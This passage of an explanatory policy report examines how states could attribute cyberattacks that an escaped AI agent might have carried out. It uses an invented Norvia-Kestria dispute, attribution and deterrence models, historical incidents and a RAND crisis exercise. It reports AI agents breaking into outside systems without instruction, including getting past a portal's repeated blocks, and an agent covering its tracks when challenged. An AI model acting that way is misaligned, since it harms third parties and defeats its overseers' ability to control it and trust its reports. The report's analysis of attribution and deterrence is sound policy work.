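| Estimate after the logs | 0.01 | Under 0.01 | 0.99 |

For the autonomous explanation, the first two clues give 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054. The same calculation gives 0.006 for a state and 0.0048 for criminals. The total is 0.0648, so the probability of the autonomous explanation is 0.054 / 0.0648, or about 83%. Nearly all the change came from the search. The signs of an AI agent hardly mattered, because spies and criminals use agents too.

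One analyst then objects that a state could have staged the search to make its attack look like an accident, and raises that likelihood from 0.02 to 0.2. The probability of the state explanation rises to about 0.51, and that of the autonomous one falls to about 0.45. The analysts have no new evidence and have changed only their assumption about how deceptive the neighbouring state might be.

Next, a developer comes forward with logs that match the intrusion and contain no order to attack the company. The analysts think such logs would almost always exist after a real accident and almost never after an attack by a state or a gang, so they raise the probability that the AI acted autonomously to about 0.99. This depends on trusting the developer. If it were a Kestrian laboratory that the government could order to produce matching logs, the logs would be as likely after a staged attack as after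 an accident. If that likelihood were 0.9 in both cases, the probabilities would return to about 0.53 for a state and 0.47 for an accident, so the logs would barely help. If the analysts thought a staged attack would come with convincing logs 20% of the time, they would put the probability of an accident at about 0.80.

The calculation also treats the clues as independent. A state that staged a search for test answers would surely use an AI agent, so those two clues would appear together and the table understates the case against the state. The figures are guesses, but the exercise still helps the analysts see what they disagree about. Here they should find out who controls the logs instead of arguing about whether the intruder was an AI.

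### When the records are missing or don't settle it

If the agent ran on an open-weight model, or on a stolen copy of a private one, no provider would have logs of what it did. In the invented example, the analysts would be left with 0.51 against 0.45, close to a coin toss. Norvia would have to rely on its own logs, payment records and intelligence, or seize the operator's computers, which may still hold the agent's instructions. A stolen copy would also mislead investigators, because its writing style would point to the company it was stolen from. That company might be able to show when the theft happened, if it had noticed.

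Even complete logs may not settle the matter if the operator's instruction was vague. The man who asked an AI system for quick money had not asked it to hack bank accounts, so the theft counted as autonomous. But if a Kestrian officer told an agent to "make trouble for Norvian trade" and it closed a port, the closure would not count as autonomous, because the officer wanted harm of that kind even without mentioning a port.

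Some instructions fall between those two, such as "find out everything you can about Norvian shipping", and their wording does not show what the operator would have accepted. The operator's later behaviour may be better evidence. If the logs show that the officer read a progress report in the fifth hour and let the agent run for another twenty-five hours, Norvia could reasonably conclude that the officer was content with what the agent was doing. A denial would be much easier to believe from an officer who tried to stop the agent within minutes.

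An agent may also go beyond a lawful order. Kestria's coastguard might ask one to compile published timetables for ships near the boundary. The agent finds gaps in the timetables, breaks into the port's scheduling system to fill them and damages the records on the way out. The logs would be genuine, and they would show that a foreign government ran the agent but never asked it to break in anywhere. Analysts who had to label the incident state, criminal or autonomous would find no single label that fit, because "state" and "autonomous" would both be partly right. Norvia would do better to estimate separately how likely it is that Kestria ran the agent and how likely it is that anyone in Kestria wanted the port shut, since it could be almost certain of the first and still think the second unlikely.

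## Could a government disguise its own attack as an AI accident?

Norvia could be almost certain that Kestria ran the agent and still doubt that anyone in Kestria wanted the port shut, so Kestria has a reason to encourage that doubt. Its ambassador could say that an agent had escaped from a government laboratory, apologise, and offer to help with the repairs. A few years ago Kestria could hardly have named a similar case, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since admitted that their test agents attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to.

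On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after the site had repeatedly blocked it. At a press conference in New York on 24 September, a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the AI had done this by itself or a state was behind it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Any government that loses control of an agent can now expect the same question.

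A government that says "our AI got out" admits the act but denies intending it. In the scheme of Malik and colleagues, Kestria would concede that its system acted and that its people had deployed it, and deny only that anyone commanded the attack. A Kestrian server or model name would be consistent with that account, and Kestria holds the instructions that could disprove it.

Governments have long made the same excuse about people. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, a history of covert action, point out that scholars use "plausible deniability" to mean either that a state denies involvement altogether, or that its leader denies personal knowledge and punishes the "rogue elephants" who supposedly acted alone. An AI agent would be a convenient scapegoat because it cannot tell a journalist who gave the order, and Kestria could delete it without arousing suspicion.

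The excuse can also be half true. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) asked whether an autonomous system that crosses a border does so by mistake or as a deliberate act of aggression. It mentioned the RQ-170, an American stealth drone that Iran captured in December 2011. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of a drone over the west of the country. American officials soon told reporters that the drone had been spying on Iran for the CIA. The operators may have lost control of it, but the force's statement left out the drone's mission.

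### Four situations that look alike

Norvia could be facing any of these:

| What really happened | What Norvia hears or finds | What could correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Kestria attacked on purpose | "Our AI got out" | Logs or intercepted messages that show an order |
| A third country attacked and framed Kestria's AI | Traces of a Kestrian laboratory's agent | Kestrian records, if Norvia trusts them |
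| Kestria hired criminals or used an agent nobody can trace | A gang, or no culprit at all | An arrest, a payment or an informant |
| A Kestrian agent really did escape | An apology that sounds like a lie | The same logs, opened early |

Framing a rival has probably become easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI may help attackers mount false flags, though an attacker with its own distinctive AI might be easier to recognise. If Kestria were innocent, it would also find it harder to clear itself by checking its laboratories' records, now that Anthropic has missed a break-in when it checked its own records.

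States have long used criminals for deniable violence. RUSI's *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment* cites a plot to murder an Iranian dissident and the dissident's companion, over which the US Justice Department charged three people in January 2024. It says Iran's intelligence ministry developed the plot. A state that hires a gang denies any part in the act, so it doesn't need to claim an accident unless somebody catches the gang.

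A state that has had a real accident may have the hardest time being believed, because people often behave suspiciously after one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Australian break-in by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, but staff didn't see the email until the next day. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. If a Kestrian state laboratory had waited that long to tell Norvia, most ministers would have assumed a cover-up. Honest accounts also change as investigators learn more, which happened with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whereas a government that had invented its story could keep it consistent.

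### What a false confession costs

A government that confesses to an AI accident gives up its chance of staying unidentified. It also faces the consequences of a real accident, which can be considerable. Albanese set up a task force, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, even though the portal involved held no personal information as far as investigators could tell. Victims may be more forgiving. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted some way to hold companies accountable but said his company was not taking legal action for the time being. Norvia would want compensation for a closed port and would certainly ask for the logs.

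Kestria would have trouble answering that request. Its real logs would contain the order, and fabricated logs would have to agree with everything Norvia already knew, which Kestria could not be sure of. In May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, the United States gave a false account without knowing how much evidence the Soviets had. American officials announced that a weather research aircraft had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen, implying that he had strayed over the border by accident. Two days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive in Soviet custody and that the Soviets had much of the plane.

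Kestria could refuse to hand over any logs, which would prove little. An innocent government might refuse too, since logs can show how capable a model is, how its developers test it and what else it has been doing. But foreign intelligence services would learn from the confession alone that Kestria has an agent able to shut down a port, and roughly where to look for it, and Kestria's allies would learn that its laboratories cannot contain their systems.

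The accident excuse also becomes less believable each time the damage falls on a rival. Suppose Norvia initially thinks an incident like this has a 75% chance of being an accident. If Kestria attacked on purpose, it would always hit something it wanted to hit, while an escaped agent might do so one time in three. After one incident that suits Kestria, the chance of an accident falls to 50%. After two it is 25%, and after three it is 10%, assuming that all three have the same explanation. The real accidents of 2026 had no such pattern. OpenAI's agents got into an American company and the website of an American ally, and one of Anthropic's victims was hit only because of its name.

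### When silence works better

For most attacks, Kestria would do better to say nothing. In 1964, British officials quoted by Cormac and Aldrich distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, at best nobody would suspect the government and at worst nobody could prove its involvement. In a deniable one, there might be decent evidence against the government, but ministers thought they could still deny involvement in parliament or at the United Nations. A government that can carry out an untraceable operation does not need an accident story. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make untraceable operations possible on a much larger scale. A nuclear attacker cannot expect to stay unidentified, because satellites detect launches and forensic scientists can study the debris, but AI might produce weapons whose origin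 is very difficult to trace.

A confession makes more sense once Kestria expects Norvia to find the operator anyway, because an apology is easier to believe before an accusation than after it. It also makes sense if Norvia is about to retaliate on a large scale or has blamed one of Kestria's allies.

Kestria might even want Norvia to know. Cormac and Aldrich argue that many covert operations are "implausibly deniable", meaning that everyone can see who is responsible but the government never acknowledges it. The pressure on the target may depend on that visibility. Cormac and Aldrich cite Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor, which was meant partly as a warning to Iran and could only work as one if nobody believed Israel's denials. An accident story could work similarly. Norvia's ministers would understand that Kestria can close their port whenever it likes, even while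 Kestria's diplomats kept apologising. But the target may miss the message. When Britain sent special forces on secret raids into Indonesia in the 1960s, communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids did not have the deterrent effect Britain intended. A really convincing accident story would also fail as a warning, because Norvia would believe it.

### Two attacks that governments called mistakes

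On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. Iraq quickly apologised and said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian target inside the zone where Iraq was attacking ships. American officials said the Stark had been outside that zone. Iraq had a possible motive, because six months earlier the world had learned that the United States was secretly selling weapons to Iran. Iraq also refused to let American investigators question the pilot.

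The United States nevertheless accepted that the attack was a mistake. President Reagan directed his anger mainly at Iran, which he blamed for the danger in the Gulf. American and Iraqi officers agreed on procedures to prevent another such attack, and in 1989 Iraq agreed to pay $27.3 million to the families of the dead.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least twenty people. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. CIA officers had miscalculated the agency's location, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. President Clinton apologised. In June an American envoy gave a detailed explanation in Beijing, and the United States later paid $4.5 million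 to the injured and the bereaved and $28 million for the building. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

The Chinese government rejected the explanation as unconvincing. Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and set fire to the consul's residence in Chengdu, and many people in China still believe the bombing was deliberate.

Evidence did not decide which explanation was believed. Washington accepted Iraq's in 1987 and Beijing rejected the American one in 1999, although the United States had explained its error more fully and punished people for it. In 1987 Washington did not want Iran to win the war, so it had little reason to quarrel with Iraq. In 1999 Beijing already opposed the air war. The Americans' reputation also counted against them, because people found it hard to believe that the world's most advanced air force had used an out-of-date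 address. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, but both suggest that Kestria would struggle to be believed, because Norvia already distrusts it over the sea boundary. A friendly country would have a much better chance of being believed, but much less reason to attack.

### Pretending to believe it

A government that doesn't believe an attack was an accident may still decide to maintain relations with the attacker. China rejected the US explanation for the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, but it accepted compensation and signed a major trade agreement with the United States six months after the bombing.

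The political scientist Austin Carson studied a more deliberate form of this in *Secret Wars* (2018). H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), in which three scholars review the book and Carson replies, describes a striking case. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns against American and allied aircraft. American intelligence soon found out, but the US government kept quiet. Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited, and that Americans might have demanded retaliation if they had learned that Soviet pilots were killing their airmen. He calls this "collusion", but a Lawfare review explains that it was mostly tacit and required no negotiation.

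The U-2 affair shows how one rival can offer the other a way to avoid blame. After exposing the American cover story that the U-2 was a weather plane, Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had not known about the flight. Eisenhower could have blamed a subordinate, but he took responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. Other disputes were already straining the summit, so it might have failed anyway.

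Norvia's ministers could make Kestria a similar offer by announcing that they accept the accident story, whatever they think privately. This would be harder than in Korea, where the American public didn't know about the Soviet pilots. Every Norvian would know about the cranes, so ministers would have to lie about why they stopped. Jessica Weeks, one of the reviewers, points out that leaders who hide their response to a threat risk looking weak, and that voters may punish them if the secret comes out. John Schuessler, another reviewer, thinks that governments kept these secrets in wars they were willing to lose, and would not do so in a war over Taiwan. Norvia might overlook a day of idle cranes, but it probably couldn't overlook deaths in a hospital.

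By the book's count, Carson's argument explains 12 of the 16 interventions he examined. All of them took place during wars already under way, unlike an attack on a port in peacetime.

### Keeping the peace or inviting another attack

The Korean War is the strongest evidence that a false story can keep the peace, because it did not become a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Cormac and Aldrich give a recent example from February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Neither side acknowledged the clash, which helped to defuse a possible crisis. A cover story lets a government hold back without appearing to back down, and gives its rival an easy way to stop.

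But the rival may not stop. Soviet airmen took part in every major air battle in Korea from late 1950 until the spring of 1953, so American silence limited the war without ending the intervention. Cormac and Aldrich warn of "salami slicing", in which a state makes a series of gains, each too small to fight over. They also cite two national security lawyers who think constant ambiguity gives an attacker a short-term advantage and makes conflict more likely in the long run. If Norvia accepts an accident in May and another in August, Kestria will reasonably expect it to accept a third.

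The Stark case suggests that a government's demands matter more than whether it believes the story. The United States accepted Iraq's explanation, but it also got new procedures and eventually compensation, and no Iraqi missile hit an American ship again during that war. Norvia could likewise accept Kestria's story in public while privately insisting on payment, the agent's shutdown and access to the laboratory. These demands would penalize a state that had lied, but a state that had really lost control of an agent would have little reason to object to most of them.

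Norvia would have to punish a confessed accident less severely than an attack, though. Otherwise, a Kestrian laboratory that really did lose control of an agent would have a strong incentive to hide it, and Norvia would learn of the next escape only when its own engineers found the agent still running.

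## How could blaming the wrong party lead to war?

If Norvia rejects a true claim that the harm was an accident, it may attack a country that meant it no harm, and that country may fight back. If it accepts a false claim, it may be attacked again. No AI accident has led to fighting between states, but most of the steps that could lead there have already happened separately.

Suppose that the agent in Norvia's port escaped from a private laboratory in Kestria, and that nobody in Kestria has noticed.

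### From an accident to a counter-attack

The damage happens to come during the boundary dispute, but to Norvia's ministers the dispute looks like the motive. Norvia's engineers could test this by asking other countries whether the same agent had been found in their systems. If it had also broken into a brewery on another continent, the dispute would be a much weaker explanation for the damage.

For the first day, nobody knows who ran the agent, and ministers who suspect different culprits want different responses, as the players did in RAND's crisis exercise. Norvia could ask the large AI developers to search their records for the stolen password. A similar comparison of records between OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the July 2026 case.

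The ministers also already suspect Kestria. In 1998, when break-ins to Pentagon computers seemed to come from Iraq, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it found the teenagers responsible, according to Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. Norvia could assign a few analysts to argue for suspects other than Kestria, including an escaped AI agent.

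By Monday evening, ships are queuing outside the port, newspapers are blaming Kestria, and ministers fear the power grid will be next. Restarting the cranes, with paper records if necessary, would relieve more of this pressure than a speech would.

Kestria's ambassador then denies everything, sincerely but wrongly. Norvia has already traced the agent to a Kestrian server, so the denial sounds like a lie and makes Kestria look guiltier than silence would have. The ambassador would do better to say that the government had ordered nothing and was now checking its laboratories. Norvia may still doubt this, since outsiders find it easier than victims do to believe in an accident. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), from the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, described the break-in at Hugging Face as the work of an AI agent "with no human direction", but the agents had not broken into any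 Chinese systems.

On Tuesday Norvia disables a Kestrian government network. International law generally gives little protection to a state that retaliates against the wrong party, even if the mistake was honest. Norvia could limit the harm by choosing a network it can switch back on, and by telling Kestria privately what it has done and on what evidence.

Kestria's leaders know that they gave no order, so they see an unprovoked attack by a neighbour with a claim on their waters. They may decide that the port story was an excuse. They could still search their laboratories before responding, and they might find the agent. But they would then have to tell an angry public that the accusation was partly right.

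### How sure is sure enough?

Norvia's ministers can decide whether to retaliate by comparing the expected gain with the expected loss. Let p be the probability that Kestria is guilty, b the gain from hitting a guilty Kestria, and c the loss from hitting an innocent one, both measured against doing nothing. The expected gain is p × b and the expected loss is (1 − p) × c, so retaliation is worthwhile if p is greater than c / (b + c).

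| What ministers believe | b | c | How sure they need to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another attack is unlikely, and an innocent Kestria would hit back hard | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Another attack is coming unless they stop it | 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Another attack is coming, and an innocent Kestria would do little | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |

In the example of the stolen naval files, analysts who allowed for staged evidence put the probability that a state was responsible at 0.51. That is far too low for the ministers in the top row but high enough for those in the bottom row. Both groups have the same evidence against Kestria and differ only in what they fear.

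A frightened government could easily misjudge c, the loss from hitting an innocent state, because c includes whatever that state does next. If c were really 10 and not 2, a government with b at 3 would need to be 77% sure it had the right state before striking.

The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. With b at 3, c at 2 and p at 0.51, striking at once is worth 1.53 − 0.98, or 0.55 on average. If Norvia could wait for developer logs that settled the question, it would strike only if Kestria were guilty, which is worth 1.53 on average. Even if the delay cut b from 3 to 1.1, waiting would still be slightly better. A minister who wants to strike immediately has to believe that delay would destroy nearly two-thirds of the benefit, or that good evidence will never arrive. Delay could do that much damage if a second attack were hours away.

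Kestria can apply the same rule after Norvia strikes, but it has no trouble identifying the attacker, since Norvia has probably announced the strike. Its p is close to 1, which is above any threshold the rule can give. Norvia may have struck when its p was only 0.51, but Kestria will be nearly certain who attacked it when it strikes back.

### Why one aggressive suspect gives the others cover

Baliga and his co-authors built a mathematical model of deterrence for cases in which the victim cannot be sure who attacked. At most one of several possible attackers gets an opportunity to strike a single defender, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, such as a server address or a style of code, which can show an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender retaliates against anyone whose probability of guilt passes the defender's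 threshold, which is the c / (b + c) rule with b and c scaled to add up to 1.

An attacker strikes if the benefit outweighs the extra risk of retaliation. That risk depends partly on how the other suspects behave. If one of them starts attacking more often, the defender will suspect it more after every incident and suspect the others less, so the others face less risk and attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues call this a "strategic complementarity", and prove that the model nevertheless has only one equilibrium, meaning one stable pattern of attacks and retaliation.

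Something like this may have happened with Titan Rain, a series of break-ins at American military networks in the early 2000s. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes how the hackers took helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software. Investigators traced the break-ins to Chinese addresses, but the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and his co-authors think American officials held back largely because China's reputation made it an obvious place for somebody else to hide.

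In the model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate a state that is aggressive and easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe that state was responsible. If Kestria often hacks its neighbours and does it clumsily, it is more likely than a quiet country to be blamed for attacks it did not carry out.

### When better detection backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can make attacks more common. In one of their invented examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it catches all look Israeli. Of the Saudi attacks it catches, half look Israeli and half are unmistakably Saudi. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%, so an attack that looks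 Israeli really is Israeli about 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is no longer certain to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia has less to fear and attacks more often, so the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli drops below 75%. Iran ends up never retaliating, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

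Very good evidence can also cause trouble when it is missing. Suppose American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. Finding it makes them certain who attacked, but not finding it gives them a new reason to think that the apparent attack was a false alarm, even if it came from a North Korean server. In the example, the code turns up in a quarter of attacks, and North Korea goes from attacking at 25% of its opportunities to 33%. Developer logs could have the same effect on Norvia. If its analysts got used to seeing Kestrian orders in the logs of hosted models, Kestria could switch to an open-weight model, and an attack without logs would then seem less likely to be Kestria's.

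In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks when it is clear who carried out the newly detected ones.

A defender can also do better by deciding its policy in advance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) advises the United States to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it is not. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by the same researchers, warns that hitting back hard after every attack risks striking the wrong party and could escalate into a catastrophic conflict.

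The model leaves out that escalation because it ends when the defender retaliates. The defender takes a fixed penalty for hitting an innocent state, which never strikes back. This is why a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model, whereas a weaker one can undermine it by tempting the defender to retaliate when it is unsure who attacked. Norvia should not take that as advice, since an innocent state could strike back and start a war.

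### A suspect that cannot be deterred

Every suspect in the model dislikes retaliation, but an escaped AI agent may not care about it or may never learn of it. The UK AI Security Institute's agent covered its tracks when challenged, so a threat might teach an agent to hide better rather than stop.

The model suggests that adding an escaped agent to the suspects would give cover to all the other attackers, because the agent attacks whenever it gets the chance and so counts as extremely aggressive. A state's aggression usually corrects itself in part, because an aggressive state attracts suspicion, suffers more retaliation and becomes choosier about when to attack, but an escaped agent would not become choosier.

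Suppose that Norvia retaliates against Kestria only when it is more than 80% sure that Kestria was behind a break-in, that all break-ins look alike, and that criminals carry out one a year. Kestria can then carry out four a year without provoking retaliation, because any one of the five is 80% likely to be Kestrian. If escaped agents add another five by accident, there are six a year that are not Kestria's, and Kestria can carry out 24, which is four more for each accidental break-in.

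That calculation assumes that Norvia's analysts know how common accidents are. If they still think that only one break-in a year is an accident, they will blame Kestria for accidents as well. A government that overestimates how often accidents happen will let attackers go free, and one that underestimates it may attack a country that did nothing.

Norvia cannot deter the agent, but it can deter people from handling agents carelessly. A laboratory will be more careful with its test environment if it expects to pay for the damage, and its government will supervise it more closely if it expects to be held responsible. This fits another result from Baliga and colleagues, that a defender should aim its extra threats at the adversaries who respond most to them, who may not be the most aggressive. Preventing accidents also works much like reducing false alarms, so a better-sealed laboratory in Kestria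 would make it easier for Norvia to deter Kestria's spies.

### Deciding whether to blame

A government can also accuse a country without striking it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models that choice as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker may or may not be vulnerable to blame, and the victim may or may not know whether it is. The victim gains g if it blames a vulnerable attacker, but loses C if it blames one that is not vulnerable, because it looks weak or the attacker retaliates. If it says nothing, it loses n, mostly because the public is angry at a government that does nothing.

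A victim that does not know the attacker's type should blame the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) / (g + C). With g = 1, C = 4 and no public anger (n = 0), the threshold is 0.8. If public anger means the victim loses 2 by staying silent (n = 2), the threshold falls to 0.4. The table on retaliation shows the same drop, but here newspaper headlines could be enough to cause it, even if ministers do not fear a second attack.

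The probability in this formula is the chance that the accused is vulnerable, not that it is guilty. This explains why victims who know the culprit sometimes stay quiet. Edwards and colleagues cite Syria, which did not immediately blame Israel for destroying its nuclear facility. Syria had no good way to hurt Israel, and accusing it without being able to retaliate would have made Syria look weak. By the same reasoning, ministers in Norvia who are under pressure to blame someone will find it more attractive to accuse a small neighbour than a great power, even if the evidence against the two is equally good.

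Peace in this game lasts only if both countries are vulnerable to each other. An accident or a third party can break it if the victim believes its rival is responsible and blames it, and the rival then finds it worthwhile to attack. Edwards and his co-authors also find that unequal skill at attribution can raise the risk of conflict. A country that cannot tell who is attacking it is likely to become a victim, and it may decide it has little to lose by attacking first.

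One way around the problem is to hold a government responsible for any attack from its territory. In 2008, after Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza, Israel warned Hamas, which governed Gaza, that it would answer for every attack from there. In the model, Hamas would then restrain Islamic Jihad, and the 2017 paper concluded that it usually had. Norvia could give Kestria a similar warning about AI agents. The warning would make sense for agents that Kestrian laboratories run, which the government can supervise. But it would be dangerous to apply it to agents that only pass through a rented Kestrian server, because anyone who wanted a war between the two countries could rent one and attack Norvia through it.

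### Catalytic war

During the Cold War, some strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction without being changed by it. It never happened, and many people came to think it unworkable.

Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that AI makes catalytic nuclear war plausible again, because a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon of its own to start one. It could hack warning systems, or feed false information to leaders who are already overwhelmed with data. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, begins with an incident from 2016. A website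 falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

In one of Johnson's hypothetical scenarios, a non-state group carries out a cyber operation against two nuclear rivals, and each thinks the other did it. One strikes first because it expects an attack, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. Johnson calls deception aimed at both sides a "double-sided" attack, and expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about each other and check less carefully.

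An escaped agent could do the same thing without planning it. If an agent from a laboratory in a third country broke into Norvia's port and a Kestrian naval base in the same week, each government could accuse the other of a real intrusion, and each would be telling the truth when it denied responsibility.

Johnson's scenarios show how such a war could start but not how likely it is, and they depend on nobody checking the evidence in time. Johnson acknowledges that software might expose a fake early, or that one side might reassure the other privately. The 2016 case was also easy to clear up because Israel knew what it had said, whereas an operator that has lost track of its own agents would not know which accusations to deny.

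### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

Actual cyber conflict has so far been much milder than in these models and scenarios. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, found persistent low-level activity against Western infrastructure, especially by Russia and China, but no catastrophic nationwide cyberattack. *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that almost all cyber operations stay below the level that states treat as a use of force. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that allegedly housed Hamas hackers, which Baliga and colleagues cite as apparently the first time a state responded to a cyber threat directly with military force. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire at the time.

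Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) gives a reason to expect this calm to last. Attribution looks hopeless because nobody bothers to trace the many small attacks. When the target is valuable, the victim has reason to spend much more on finding the attacker, and allies are more willing to help. Such attacks are also usually harder to carry out, so the attacker has more chances to make a mistake. Attackers know this and mostly leave the most valuable targets alone. Lindsay concludes that deterrence works for the targets countries most need to protect, though it usually fails for others.

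Part of this argument still holds now that AI agents exist. A government whose main port had closed would investigate much harder than the companies that didn't notice Claude breaking in, and an AI developer that heard about the port would have a strong reason to search its records. But the argument also relies on the attacker's caution, which is missing if no person or state ordered the attack. A spy agency might decide that a port is too dangerous a target during a boundary dispute, whereas an escaped agent would not consider the danger at all. Difficult attacks also need fewer people than they did in 2015, so investigators have fewer human mistakes to find.

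Better attribution also takes time. Even after an attack as costly as NotPetya, Britain and the United States took months to blame Russia in public. When the stakes are higher, investigators work harder, but ministers are also less willing to wait for their findings.

### The missile at Przewodów

Poland is the best recent example of a country whose government did wait. On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing about a hundred missiles at Ukraine, a missile landed on a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few miles from the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

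Almost everything pointed to Russia. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, called the strike a Russian attack on collective security. Poland put some of its forces on higher alert, and its foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador. Russia's defence ministry denied responsibility and called the reports a deliberate provocation, but few people in the West had reason to believe it.

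Within hours, President Biden said that the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said it was very probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile and that nothing suggested an intentional attack. NATO's secretary-general agreed but held Russia ultimately responsible, because Ukraine had been defending itself. The Associated Press withdrew its report. Zelensky continued for a time to insist that the missile was not Ukrainian, but in 2023 Polish investigators concluded that it was.

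Russia's denial was correct, but it did almost nothing to clear Russia. The allies relied on their own observations, including the missile's path and its wreckage. Polish officials had also been careful on the first night to call the missile "Russian-made", which was true whichever side had fired it, because both armies used that missile. Norvia's ministers could be equally careful by saying only that the agent came through a Kestrian server, which is all they know.

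Poland had advantages that Norvia lacks. Officials there could use radar tracks, which an AI agent doesn't leave, and Poland was not attacked again while they were checking. Poland's allies would also have had to fight in any war that followed, so they had a strong reason to examine the evidence before anyone fired back.

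## How do officials and the public react when the culprit is uncertain?

Poland and its allies checked before they acted, but one case does not show how governments usually behave. Records of such decisions often stay secret for decades, so researchers have instead put officials in mock cabinet meetings and asked members of the public and trainee officers how they would respond to invented attacks.

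### RAND's attack with no known culprit

The exercise closest to Norvia's problem is RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 players, who acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. Of the 50 people who took part, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, 15 of them junior.

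Players first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody could say who was responsible.

If China had done it, players thought it was an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, particularly in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI had done it on its own, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks before the agent spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players could not hedge by doing a little of each.

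Players found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and planning how to disable dangerous machines. Although doubt about the culprit was a reason to hold back, players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

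About a week later in game time, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate and had no known motive. All four groups now thought cooperation with China was vital, but a government that had spent the week preparing to fight China would have been badly placed to ask for it.

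Players thought the United States lacked much of what it would need. To attribute the attack, they wanted experts who could analyse an AI model quickly, a reliable way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. Many pointed out that the people with these skills mostly work for AI companies. They also asked for:

- a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them, which would need the help of the companies that make and run them
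- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- communications that a rogue agent could not have compromised
- ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis
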